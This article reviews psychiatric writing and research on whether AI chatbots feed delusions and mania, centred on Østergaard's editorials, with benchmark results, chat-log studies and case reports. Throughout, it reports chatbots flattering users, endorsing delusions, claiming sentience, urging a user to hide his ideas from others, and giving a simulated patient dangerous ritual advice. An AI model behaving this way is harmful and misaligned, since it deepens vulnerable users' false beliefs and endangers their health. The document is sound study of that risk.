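# Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica and the editorials on chatbots and delusions

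## The journal and where each editorial appeared

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* is a monthly, peer-reviewed psychiatry journal founded in Copenhagen in 1926 and now published by Wiley. In August 2025 it carried a three-page editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), about reports that conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT had fed some users' delusions, false beliefs that no evidence will change. Østergaard had first raised that possibility in a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, a separate journal. The two editorials are easy to confuse because they share an author and a hypothesis, and the second follows up on the first.

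### The journal

The Danish neurologist Knud H. Krabbe founded the journal as *Acta psychiatrica et neurologica*, and for its first decades it served both neurologists and psychiatrists. CRL's library record, *Acta psychiatrica et neurologica*, lists 25 volumes up to 1950, with articles in English, French and German. According to Heidelberg University Library's *Acta psychiatrica Scandinavica*, the journal took its present title with volume 37 in 1961 and from then on covered only psychiatry. Neurology moved to a sister journal. Munksgaard, a Copenhagen publisher, published the psychiatric journal until 2001, followed by Blackwell and then Wiley.

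The word "Scandinavica" reflects the journal's history more than its ownership. The entry for *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in PubsHub, a directory of medical journals, lists no sponsoring association. An editorial there therefore expresses its author's view and is not endorsed by any Nordic psychiatric society.

*Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* is an international journal with a mainly clinical focus, written for both practising psychiatrists and researchers, according to its page on a Wolters Kluwer platform that sells access to medical literature. The page lists Ida Hageman as editor and gives an impact factor of 5 for 2024, which means that articles from the previous two years were cited about five times each, on average, in 2024. Older descriptions still give the 2021 figure of 7.7. MEDLINE, the main index of medical research, has covered the journal since 1965, according to the US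 National Library of Medicine's catalogue. It is an established specialist journal that a working psychiatrist might well read, but its standing doesn't make everything it publishes, such as a three-page editorial, a research finding.

### Østergaard

Østergaard is a professor at Aarhus University and leads a research unit at the Department of Affective Disorders at Aarhus University Hospital. Affective disorders are mood disorders, chiefly depression and bipolar disorder. His 2014 doctoral thesis was on psychotic depression, in which a severely depressed person also has delusions or hallucinations, so he had been studying delusions for years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

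He also builds AI tools. Part of his research uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large sets of past cases, to improve treatment and prevention with data from patients' records. Another part concerns rating scales for the severity of mental illness. His warning about chatbots came from someone who wants more AI in psychiatry, at least of certain kinds. It began with his own use of ChatGPT. He said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that after experimenting with it, he had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people who are prone to developing delusions.

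Østergaard was a deputy editor of *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in 2025, the year his editorial on chatbots and delusions appeared.

### The vocabulary

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. Being fixed distinguishes it from the ordinary false beliefs that people drop when somebody shows them otherwise. A person with the delusion that the neighbours have wired the flat will go on believing it after an electrician has opened every wall and found nothing.

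Psychosis is a wider term than delusion. It means losing touch with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. It occurs in schizophrenia, but also in severe depression, in bipolar disorder and after taking some drugs. Someone is prone to psychosis if they are at raised risk of it, for example because of earlier illness or severe mental illness in the family. Mania is a period of abnormally elated or irritable mood and high energy, sometimes with delusions, so the categories overlap. For example, a man who has hardly slept for a week, talks without pause and is certain that he alone can rescue the economy is both manic and psychotic.

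An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that uses a large language model to converse in ordinary language. The model is a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes each reply a piece at a time. Developers then adjust the model, partly using feedback from users. Østergaard told Aarhus University that optimizing a product for what users respond well to leads to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users whatever they say. Most people can dismiss the flattery, but he worries about people who are developing a delusion and need someone to steer them back to reality.

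The press calls the feared result "AI psychosis", meaning delusions or other psychotic symptoms that arise or worsen during chatbot use. The term is a popular label, not a diagnosis, and the psychiatric viewpoint article *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* uses it only descriptively.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" causes more confusion than any other word in this field because it has two meanings. In psychiatry, it means a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice in an empty room. In computing, it has come to mean a confident false answer from a language model, such as a citation to a court case that never took place.

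Østergaard objected to the second usage before he published anything on chatbots and delusions. In May 2023 he and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a centre for humanities computing at Aarhus, published *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations* (2023), also in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They argued that the metaphor is imprecise and may stigmatize people who have real hallucinations, as Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* summarizes. A language model has no senses, so it cannot perceive something absent, and the word doesn't describe what went wrong. Østergaard and Nielbo wanted labels that identify the error, such as "non sequitur" for a conclusion that does not follow from what came before, or "hasty generalization" for a broad rule drawn from too few instances. They argued that sorting errors this way could help developers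 better understand what produces them and make the models more reliable. They asked GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 for suggestions because they thought a critic of a term ought to offer a replacement.

Others shared the complaint but preferred a different replacement. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a letter in which Thornton proposed "confabulation" as closer to clinical usage and less stigmatizing. That seems a partial improvement at best, because confabulation is also a clinical term, for the false memories some patients use to fill gaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Østergaard and Nielbo's labels avoid borrowing another symptom, but they are hard to apply, because the user has to know what kind of mistake the model made and not merely that the answer was false. Neither proposal has displaced "hallucination". Three years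 later, in PsySSA's *When AI Meets Schizophrenia* (2026), South African psychologists were still reminding the public that computing had borrowed the word from psychiatry.

A chatbot can give a false answer, such as an invented court case, without anyone being ill. When a user develops a delusion, the illness is in the user, and the chatbot may have contributed simply by agreeing, without inventing any facts. In practice, this means a model that made fewer factual errors could still be sycophantic.

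### The sequence of publications

Østergaard's writings on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) are short and appeared in three journals. Two of the journals have names that begin with "Acta", so from here on *Acta* alone means *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*.

| Date | Journal, issue and pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Schizophrenia Bulletin* 49(5), 1105–1107 | "Hallucination" as a word for AI errors, with Nielbo |
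| August 2023, online | *Schizophrenia Bulletin* 49(6), 1418–1419 | Editorial: whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis |
| June 2024 | *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* 149(6), 441–444 | Generative AI as a way to illustrate hallucinations and delusions |
| August 2025, online | *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* 152(4), 257–259 | Editorial: chatbots and delusions, after the first reported cases |
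| 2025 | *Acta Neuropsychiatrica* | Editorial: chatbots and mania |
| 2026 | *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* 153(4), 301–303 | Study of patient records, with two colleagues |

Østergaard first published the hypothesis in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, and *Acta* published his second editorial on it in 2025. When the first appeared there were no verified cases, as PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* notes, and he illustrated the danger with imagined ones. He described the change between the two editorials in the subtitle of the second, "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

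The first piece *Acta* published was more hopeful. In *Can generative artificial intelligence facilitate illustration of- and communication regarding hallucinations and delusions?* (2024), Østergaard proposed that patients use image or video generators to show relatives, friends and clinical staff what they see and believe. According to the systematic review *Use of generative artificial intelligence (AI) in psychiatry and mental health care*, the hoped-for benefits include better understanding, less stigma and a clearer picture of how severe the symptoms are, which can guide treatment.

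The journal as a whole had a similar interest in what technology could do for patients. In March 2025, five months before the editorial on delusions, it ran a special issue on digital psychiatry. Glenthøj and Faurholt-Jepsen (2025) introduced it in *Special Issue on Digital Psychiatry* by citing a World Health Organization estimate that up to 71% of people worldwide with severe mental illnesses such as psychosis receive no treatment. This shortage of care explains much of the appeal of software in this field. It also means many of the people Østergaard worries about have no clinician who might notice a change in them.

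The mania editorial appeared in *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*, not in either of the journals that carried the two on delusions. Cambridge University Press publishes the journal, and its page *Acta Neuropsychiatrica* lists Gregers Wegener of Aarhus University as editor and describes a focus on translational neuropsychiatry, the work of carrying laboratory discoveries through to the clinic. SCNP's *Editorial Board* lists Østergaard among the journal's associate editors.

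### What an editorial can show

An editorial is a short opinion article in a journal. The writer may propose a hypothesis, give reasons for taking it seriously and ask other researchers to test it. The editorial does not report such a test, though readers may easily assume it does when they see the phrase "published in a peer-reviewed journal".

*Acta* received the 2025 editorial on 24 July 2025 and accepted it on 26 July. Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* gives a median of 124 days from submission to acceptance for a sample of 100 of the journal's articles from 2024 and 2025, with half taking between 88 and 156 days. Those months include review by outside experts and the authors' revisions, and two days leave almost no time for either. This is not improper, since journals commonly handle opinion pieces quickly and in-house, and an author who is also a deputy editor will know what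 the journal wants. But the acceptance shows only that the editors thought the argument worth printing, and is not an independent check on whether it is right.

The editorial form has a deeper limit, which more time in review would not have removed. To say that a chatbot caused a person's delusion is to make a claim about what would have happened to that person without it. Psychosis often begins in people who have never used a chatbot, and someone who is already becoming ill may turn to one at all hours because of the illness. A press story about heavy use followed by delusions is consistent with either the chatbot causing the delusions or the illness causing the heavy use. An editorial that gathers such stories can show that the question is worth asking, and perhaps urgent, but not how often delusions follow heavy use or whether the chatbot caused them.

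Other kinds of publication can provide stronger evidence than an editorial. A case report covers one patient, but a clinician has at least examined that patient and considered other explanations, such as drugs or physical illness. In a study of patient records, like the one *Acta* published in 2026, researchers can look for such cases across a whole health service. Like a case report, though, it can't show what would have happened to the patients without the chatbot. Experiments come closest to showing this, because researchers can compare people who talked to a chatbot with similar people who did not.

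Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but he does not claim that his editorials settle the matter. He added that "my personal opinion is quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis empirically.

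## How chatbots might cause or worsen delusions

Østergaard's two editorials gave different explanations of how chatbots might cause or worsen delusions. The 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* was mainly about how a chatbot feels like a person and its users can't see how it works. The 2025 editorial in *Acta* was about chatbots' tendency to agree with people. Researchers have since tested this tendency far more than the features described in 2023, and the evidence for it is better, though nearly all of it concerns what chatbots write rather than what people come to believe.

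### The 2023 argument: a machine that seems human

In 2023, Østergaard argued that ChatGPT's replies are so lifelike that users easily get the impression of a person at the other end, even though they know there isn't one. He suggested that this cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs, might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, especially if the chatbot also confirmed their far-fetched ideas. He added that hardly any users know how a language model arrives at its answers, which leaves room for speculation that, in some people, turns into paranoia.

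He made up statements by patients to show clinicians what they might one day hear. In the one about persecution, as PsyPost paraphrases it, the patient says a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. Another concerns a delusion of reference, in which a person takes something neutral, such as a song on the radio, as a message meant for them. This patient says they can tell from the chatbot's wording that it is sending them a personal message they are not allowed to pass on. The patient with a delusion of grandeur says they have been up all night with the chatbot, have worked out how to cut carbon and save the planet, and have just emailed the idea to Al Gore.

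The first two patients fit the idea that people form paranoid explanations of chatbots because they can't see how they work. The third patient's case can be explained by a chatbot repeatedly calling an idea a good one, without the dissonance or the mystery about how chatbots work. Two years later, Østergaard made this reinforcement the central mechanism in his account.

The dissonance premise can be checked against real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model before GPT-5. The researchers drew up 28 codes, such as whether the chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. When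 they checked 560 messages by hand, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time.

All 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient. The chatbot claimed emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient in 18 of the logs and in 21% of all chatbot messages. Its lifelikeness therefore does seem to matter, but dissonance is a poor description of these users. At least when they wrote those messages, they had decided the chatbot was a person and were no longer torn between that impression and the knowledge that it was a machine. They could have felt dissonance earlier and resolved it through the delusion, but that can't be determined from the logs.

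In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) found little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more open to its influence. They cite one study, using general-knowledge questions, in which how much people changed their beliefs depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was.

The premise about hidden workings has some support, though more for secret messages than for spying. A narrative review, *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, connects fears of surveillance mainly with recommendation algorithms, which can match content to a person so closely that they feel watched. It connects chatbots more with delusions of reference, because a fluent reply encourages the reader to think somebody meant it. In the chat logs, three of the 19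 users felt watched, while nine had pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. These numbers fit the example of the email to Al Gore better than the example of the spies. But the logs probably understate persecutory delusions, because someone who thinks an intelligence agency runs the chatbot is unlikely to send their conversations to a university.

### The 2025 argument: a machine that agrees

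In 2025 Østergaard argued that sycophancy, which comes from training chatbots on what users respond well to, can lead a chatbot to mirror a user's belief even when it is delusional. He tied this to Bayesian accounts of psychosis, which treat the mind as weighing evidence much as a statistician would. On these accounts, people with psychosis give too much weight to evidence for a belief and too little to evidence against it. A user prone to psychosis mentions a slightly odd idea, the chatbot supports it, the user comes back with a slightly odder version, and after enough rounds the idea has become a delusion.

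A small calculation shows how fast this could go. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the editorial. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his employer's emails contain coded messages for him, which is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the odds he should hold after a chatbot agrees with him:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

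If he assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, each agreeing reply doubles his odds. After seven replies, his odds are 2⁷ to 99, or 128 to 99, and his belief is 128/227, about 56%. After ten, it is about 91%.

His multiplication is correct, but the 2 is wrong. A chatbot that agrees with everything is equally likely to agree whether he is right or wrong, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds should stay at 1 to 99 however many replies he collects. Real chatbots sometimes disagree, so the first agreeing reply may carry a little information. The seventh adds hardly any, because the same model wrote all seven, and each later reply followed its earlier agreement in the same conversation. Agreement from seven colleagues who had each read the emails separately would be stronger evidence.

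People who aren't prone to psychosis can make this mistake too. Dohnány and colleagues write that users in general underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. They add that people with psychosis also tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence, a habit psychologists call jumping to conclusions. If the man quadrupled his odds at each reply instead of doubling them, four replies would take him past 70%.

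Overweighting new evidence can't fully explain a delusion, though. If that were his only error, his sister could talk him out of the belief as fast as the chatbot had talked him into it, and a belief that gives way so easily isn't a delusion. The Bayesian account also requires that he neglect contrary evidence, and the chatbot's agreement doesn't explain why he would.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

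The claim that user feedback makes chatbots agree with users has an unusually well-documented example, because OpenAI published an account of its own failure. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

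In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a model update had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health.

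OpenAI's checks before release had failed to catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because the users liked it. People preferred the more sycophantic model, as one would expect from Østergaard's 2025 argument.

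The GPT-4o update is less clear as evidence about cause. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and its early assessment was only that each may have played a part. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update was also live for less than a week, so it can't by itself explain a delusion that grew over months. If GPT-4o fed such delusions, the versions before and after the update must have been sycophantic too.

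### Replies to single psychotic statements

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry*, tested how ChatGPT responds to psychotic statements. The researchers wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, covering delusional ideas, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganized speech. They paired each with a control statement of similar length and structure but no psychotic content. In August 2025 they gave all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, the paid default GPT-5 Auto, and its predecessor GPT-4o. Clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

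Shen and colleagues found that, for the free version, the odds of a worse rating were about 26 times as high for psychotic statements as for controls (95% confidence interval 12 to 54). For GPT-5 Auto, they were about 9 times as high (3 to 24). News reports described the first result as "26 times more likely", which overstates it because a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If, hypothetically, 10% of control replies had drawn a poor rating, the odds would be 1 to 9. Odds 26 times as high would be 26 to 9, a probability of 74%, or about seven times as likely.

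Amandeep Jutla, the study's senior author, said in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) that the team found no statistical difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. Jutla also thought the study might understate the problem because it tested single replies to single statements, while most of the reported cases involved very long conversations.

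The test is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because its single score doesn't show whether a reply was rated poorly for endorsing a delusion, missing the urgency or failing to suggest help. The statements were also fairly overt, whereas the 2025 argument begins with an idea that is only slightly odd. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment with simulated users by Yeung and colleagues, in which chatbots were more likely to reinforce delusions that the user expressed subtly, which is worrying for people in the early stages.

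### Long conversations and newer models

The chat logs do cover long conversations, and most of the chatbot messages in them are sycophantic. Moore and colleagues put the share at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. It told one user that an insight was the kind of thing that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP".

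The researchers counted reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has just said, as sycophancy, although therapists routinely do the same. These summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. A more serious limitation is that the study has no comparison group. Everyone in it had reported harm, many came from a support group, and nobody knows how often GPT-4o flattered the hundreds of millions of people who came to no harm. If it flattered them just as much, sycophancy might still contribute to delusions, but it couldn't explain why these 19 users developed them and the others didn't.

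In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) compared five models using the same simulated conversation. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of GPT-5. The team then gave each model none, some or all of that conversation, followed by test messages, such as one in which Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant. When Lee described his reflection as a malevolent being, GPT-4o suggested a paranormal investigator, and Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards.

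Conversation length strongly affected some models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. The team tested the original 2024 release, not the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the model had this weakness from the start. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 responded more safely with the longer history. The team collected only one reply per model for each test message and amount of history, but the gap between the two groups is too wide to be due to chance. Chatbots therefore do not inevitably agree with delusions, and the 2025 argument is better read as a claim about particular models.

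GPT-4o also scored much higher for accepting Lee's delusions as true (2.13) than for praising him (1.00). "Sycophancy" usually covers both behaviors, but a developer who reduced only the praise would still have a chatbot that accepts delusions, which is more dangerous.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by replaying 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 harmed users and having each model write its own reply at every turn. A second model judged the replies. One set of scores covers delusional behaviour, which includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be sentient. The chatbots' original replies scored 86%, and GPT-5.4 scored 16%. The researchers had picked out especially harmful stretches, however, and GPT-4o scored only 50% when they reran it on the same material, so the fair comparison is 50% with 16%, which is still a large drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro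 scored 64%, and a version of Grok 4.20 scored 70%.

Longer histories made GPT-5.4 worse, which seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer, but the two studies used different material. Lee's story builds up to open delusion, which may be easier for a model to recognize than the messier histories of real users. Across *DelusionEval*, adding 100 earlier messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, while Moore and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect on sycophancy from zero, so long conversations must do something besides make a chatbot more flattering. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have released others since.

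### From the chatbot's words to the user's beliefs

All these tests measure what chatbots write. There is much less evidence for the last step of the 2025 argument, that repeated agreement strengthens a person's belief. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which the user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then reinforce the user's beliefs. They compare it to *folie à deux*, the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and sustain in each other. To try out the idea, they ran 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

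The demonstration is neat, but it only shows how language models affect each other. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia, so their instructions produced part of the effect. They accept that they can learn little about human thinking from simulated users.

### The objection that the risk is not new

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the Swedish psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have always built their delusions from whatever media were around them. Patients have believed that the radio, then television, then websites were sending them personal messages. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was acting on them through invisible wires. On this view, the chatbot supplies the theme of the delusion, and without it the illness would have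 produced a delusion with another theme.

The objection seriously weakens the 2023 argument. Few people know how a television works either, and a newsreader seems to address the viewer directly. If chatbots were only lifelike and hard to understand, there would be little reason to expect more delusions from them than from television.

The history of earlier media weakens Østergaard's 2025 argument much less, because a television can't answer. A man who thinks a newsreader is sending him signals has to do all the interpreting himself, and the newsreader never confirms his belief. A chatbot can tell him that he is right, suggest what the signals mean and ask what he noticed next. Carlbring and Andersson concede that interactivity may change the risk and that it makes collusion with a delusion easier. They contrast this with psychotherapy, which depends on a balance of support and gentle confrontation.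 Their disagreement with Østergaard is therefore narrower than their title suggests. They deny that "AI psychosis" is a new kind of illness, but his argument doesn't require it to be one. Finding out whether chatbots make delusions more common, or only give them new content, requires evidence from patients rather than the history of earlier media.

### The separate hypothesis about mania

Later in 2025, in *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*, Østergaard proposed that chatbots might also trigger or prolong mania. He thought some of the people in press reports about delusions had probably been manic. While the concern with delusions is that the chatbot confirms a false belief, he suggested four other mechanisms for mania: the chatbot reinforces elated mood and self-esteem, keeps pace with racing thoughts and talkativeness, fuels hypersexuality, and reduces the user's sleep. He compared the process to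 emotion contagion, in which one person catches another's mood. If he is right, a chatbot that corrected every false belief but stayed cheerful, replied instantly and was available all night could still be risky for someone with bipolar disorder.

His test was a single conversation on a new, free ChatGPT account, in which he pretended to be at least hypomanic (in a milder state of mania). By its third reply, ChatGPT was telling him that he had earned his thrill. It followed his jumps from topic to topic and asked for more ideas. It helped him write a flirtatious text message to a waitress who had served him at a family dinner, and it drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. He could only infer the fourth mechanism, since the conversation could have gone on through the night but didn't, and he lost no sleep.

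Østergaard admits that this was one conversation, that he held it to prove a point and that he may have steered the chatbot's replies. He still thinks the replies more likely than not resemble what people with bipolar disorder receive. He may be right, but the conversation shows only how ChatGPT answered a psychiatrist playing a role, not whether such answers would raise a real patient's mood further.

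At the end, Østergaard stopped pretending and asked ChatGPT whether it could see the problem. It replied with a sensible list of risks, including the reinforcement of manic thinking, and he wondered whether chatbots could check their own conversations this way without being prompted. The reply is weak evidence that they could, because he had just told ChatGPT what the problem was and it only had to agree. He also noticed that it congratulated him on making the point.

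## Evidence from patients

In his 2025 editorial in *Acta*, Østergaard asked for clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments. Aarhus University summarized what he wanted from each. Case reports would replace press stories with clinicians' accounts of how delusions developed alongside chatbot use. Interviews can show what the experience was like and suggest mechanisms, but a patient can't know what would have happened without the chatbot. Experiments provide the best evidence of the three about cause. In them, volunteers would talk to chatbots while researchers measured their thoughts, mood and brain activity.

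Clinicians have since published several case reports, but interviews are scarcer. Moore and colleagues, who collected the chat logs of 19 harmed users, interviewed many of them in separate work and say that the users' accounts matched the logs. But the researchers had no official diagnoses for most of these users. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied more people in less depth, analysing 185 written accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, had gathered through a web form. The affected people wrote 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the other 90. Clinical raters judged that 102 accounts described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the raters agreed on whether an account described a delusion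 only 71% of the time, perhaps because people seldom say in a short account how firmly someone held a belief.

There don't seem to be any experiments yet on how chatbots affect delusions in people. A review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left participants surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with another person. So a chatbot's agreement can shift people's judgement, at least about quarrels. Work closer to psychosis still relies on simulated users. *AI Psychosis* (2026), for example, uses simulated users built from old Reddit posts. It would also be unethical to try to give a patient a delusion, but researchers could randomly assign patients who already use chatbots to a less agreeable one and see whether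 they do better.

### The 2026 study of patient records

*Acta*'s 2026 study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026), most resembles a large set of very short case reports. The researchers searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They included every patient with at least one contact between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, a total of 53,974 patients and 10.7 million clinical notes. They used 22 search terms: "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients.

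Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently assessed the notes for signs that chatbot use might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and settled doubtful cases by discussion. They found possible harm in 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11, suicidality or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. The other 16 patients fell into seven smaller categories, including mania, obsessions and depression. To protect patients' identities, the researchers gave no counts below five and described no individual case.

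Their broad definition of possible harm covered a patient whose delusion was about a chatbot, whatever the chatbot had said, and a patient who had asked one about suicide methods. The count of 11 patients with delusions therefore does not establish that a chatbot agreed with each of them. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely, and 20 who used chatbots for practical tasks.

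Dividing 38 by 53,974 (0.07%) or by 126 (30%) does not give the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients. The first figure is probably too low, because it includes patients who never used a chatbot and treats everyone whom staff never asked about chatbots as unharmed. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only Gemini, Character.AI or "artificial intelligence". The second figure is probably too high, because clinicians are more likely to record that a patient uses ChatGPT when the use seems worrying.

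The true rate could be far from both figures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20,000 of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one in ten harmful cases. The true rate would then be 380 in 20,000, or 1.9%, which is 27 times the first figure and about a sixteenth of the second.

Østergaard said in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". He is very likely right that staff missed cases, but the study gives no way of estimating how many. Staff mentioned chatbots more often in the notes over the period, and he attributes part of the rise in harmful cases to greater awareness among staff.

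Olsen and colleagues caution that they cannot say whether chatbots harmed any of the 38 patients, because they do not know what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

### Two case reports

Case reports contain the individual detail that the Danish researchers had to leave out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and a prescription stimulant, and had no history of psychosis or mania. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work, so ignorance of the technology, a factor Østergaard stressed in 2023, can't explain her case.

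After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, a woman began using GPT-4o. She came to suspect that her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to unlock that version. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved on an antipsychotic, and she went home after seven days.

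Three months later she became psychotic again. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept little because of air travel, and she was using ChatGPT heavily. It now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, and its role in this episode may have been coincidental. They conclude from the chat logs that it did help the delusions form in the first episode.

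Other published cases have similar complications. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports AI-themed psychosis alongside substance-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use.

In August 2026, Østergaard and Danish colleagues posted a preprint about a patient whose case is much harder to explain this way. He was in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use. According to his smartwatch, he generally slept about eight hours a night. He had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment, which impressed him. Over the following weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and that his ability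 to predict the stock market would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these ideas and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. About three months after the upload, he contacted several politicians, much like the patient Østergaard had imagined emailing Al Gore, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department.

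He told the staff there that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but they didn't ask further. The chatbot's part came to light because, about six months after leaving hospital, he read an article about chatbots and delusions in the Danish weekly *Weekendavisen*. The article said the newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log, which made the grandiosity much clearer and settled the diagnosis as a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes other cases in which clinicians knew about the chatbot but not what the patient had told it. A records search might have found the word "ChatGPT" in this man's notes without finding any harm.

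A close relative of the man was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, his thesis was due, and a foot injury kept him from exercising regularly. He is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard and his co-authors write that they fully agree, which is hard to reconcile with their admission that they don't know what would have happened without it. First manic episodes occur at his age in people who have no family history and don't use chatbots, and stress like his can precede them.

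The timing is the report's best evidence that the chatbot contributed to the patient's illness. He uploaded his diary about a month before his family noticed a change in him, so the heavy use came before the visible illness. But giving a chatbot 200 pages of one's diary could itself be an early sign of mania. He was well seven months after discharge, though he never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. This suggests a temporary cause, but both the stress and the intense chatbot use may have been temporary.

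### First episodes at a US medical centre

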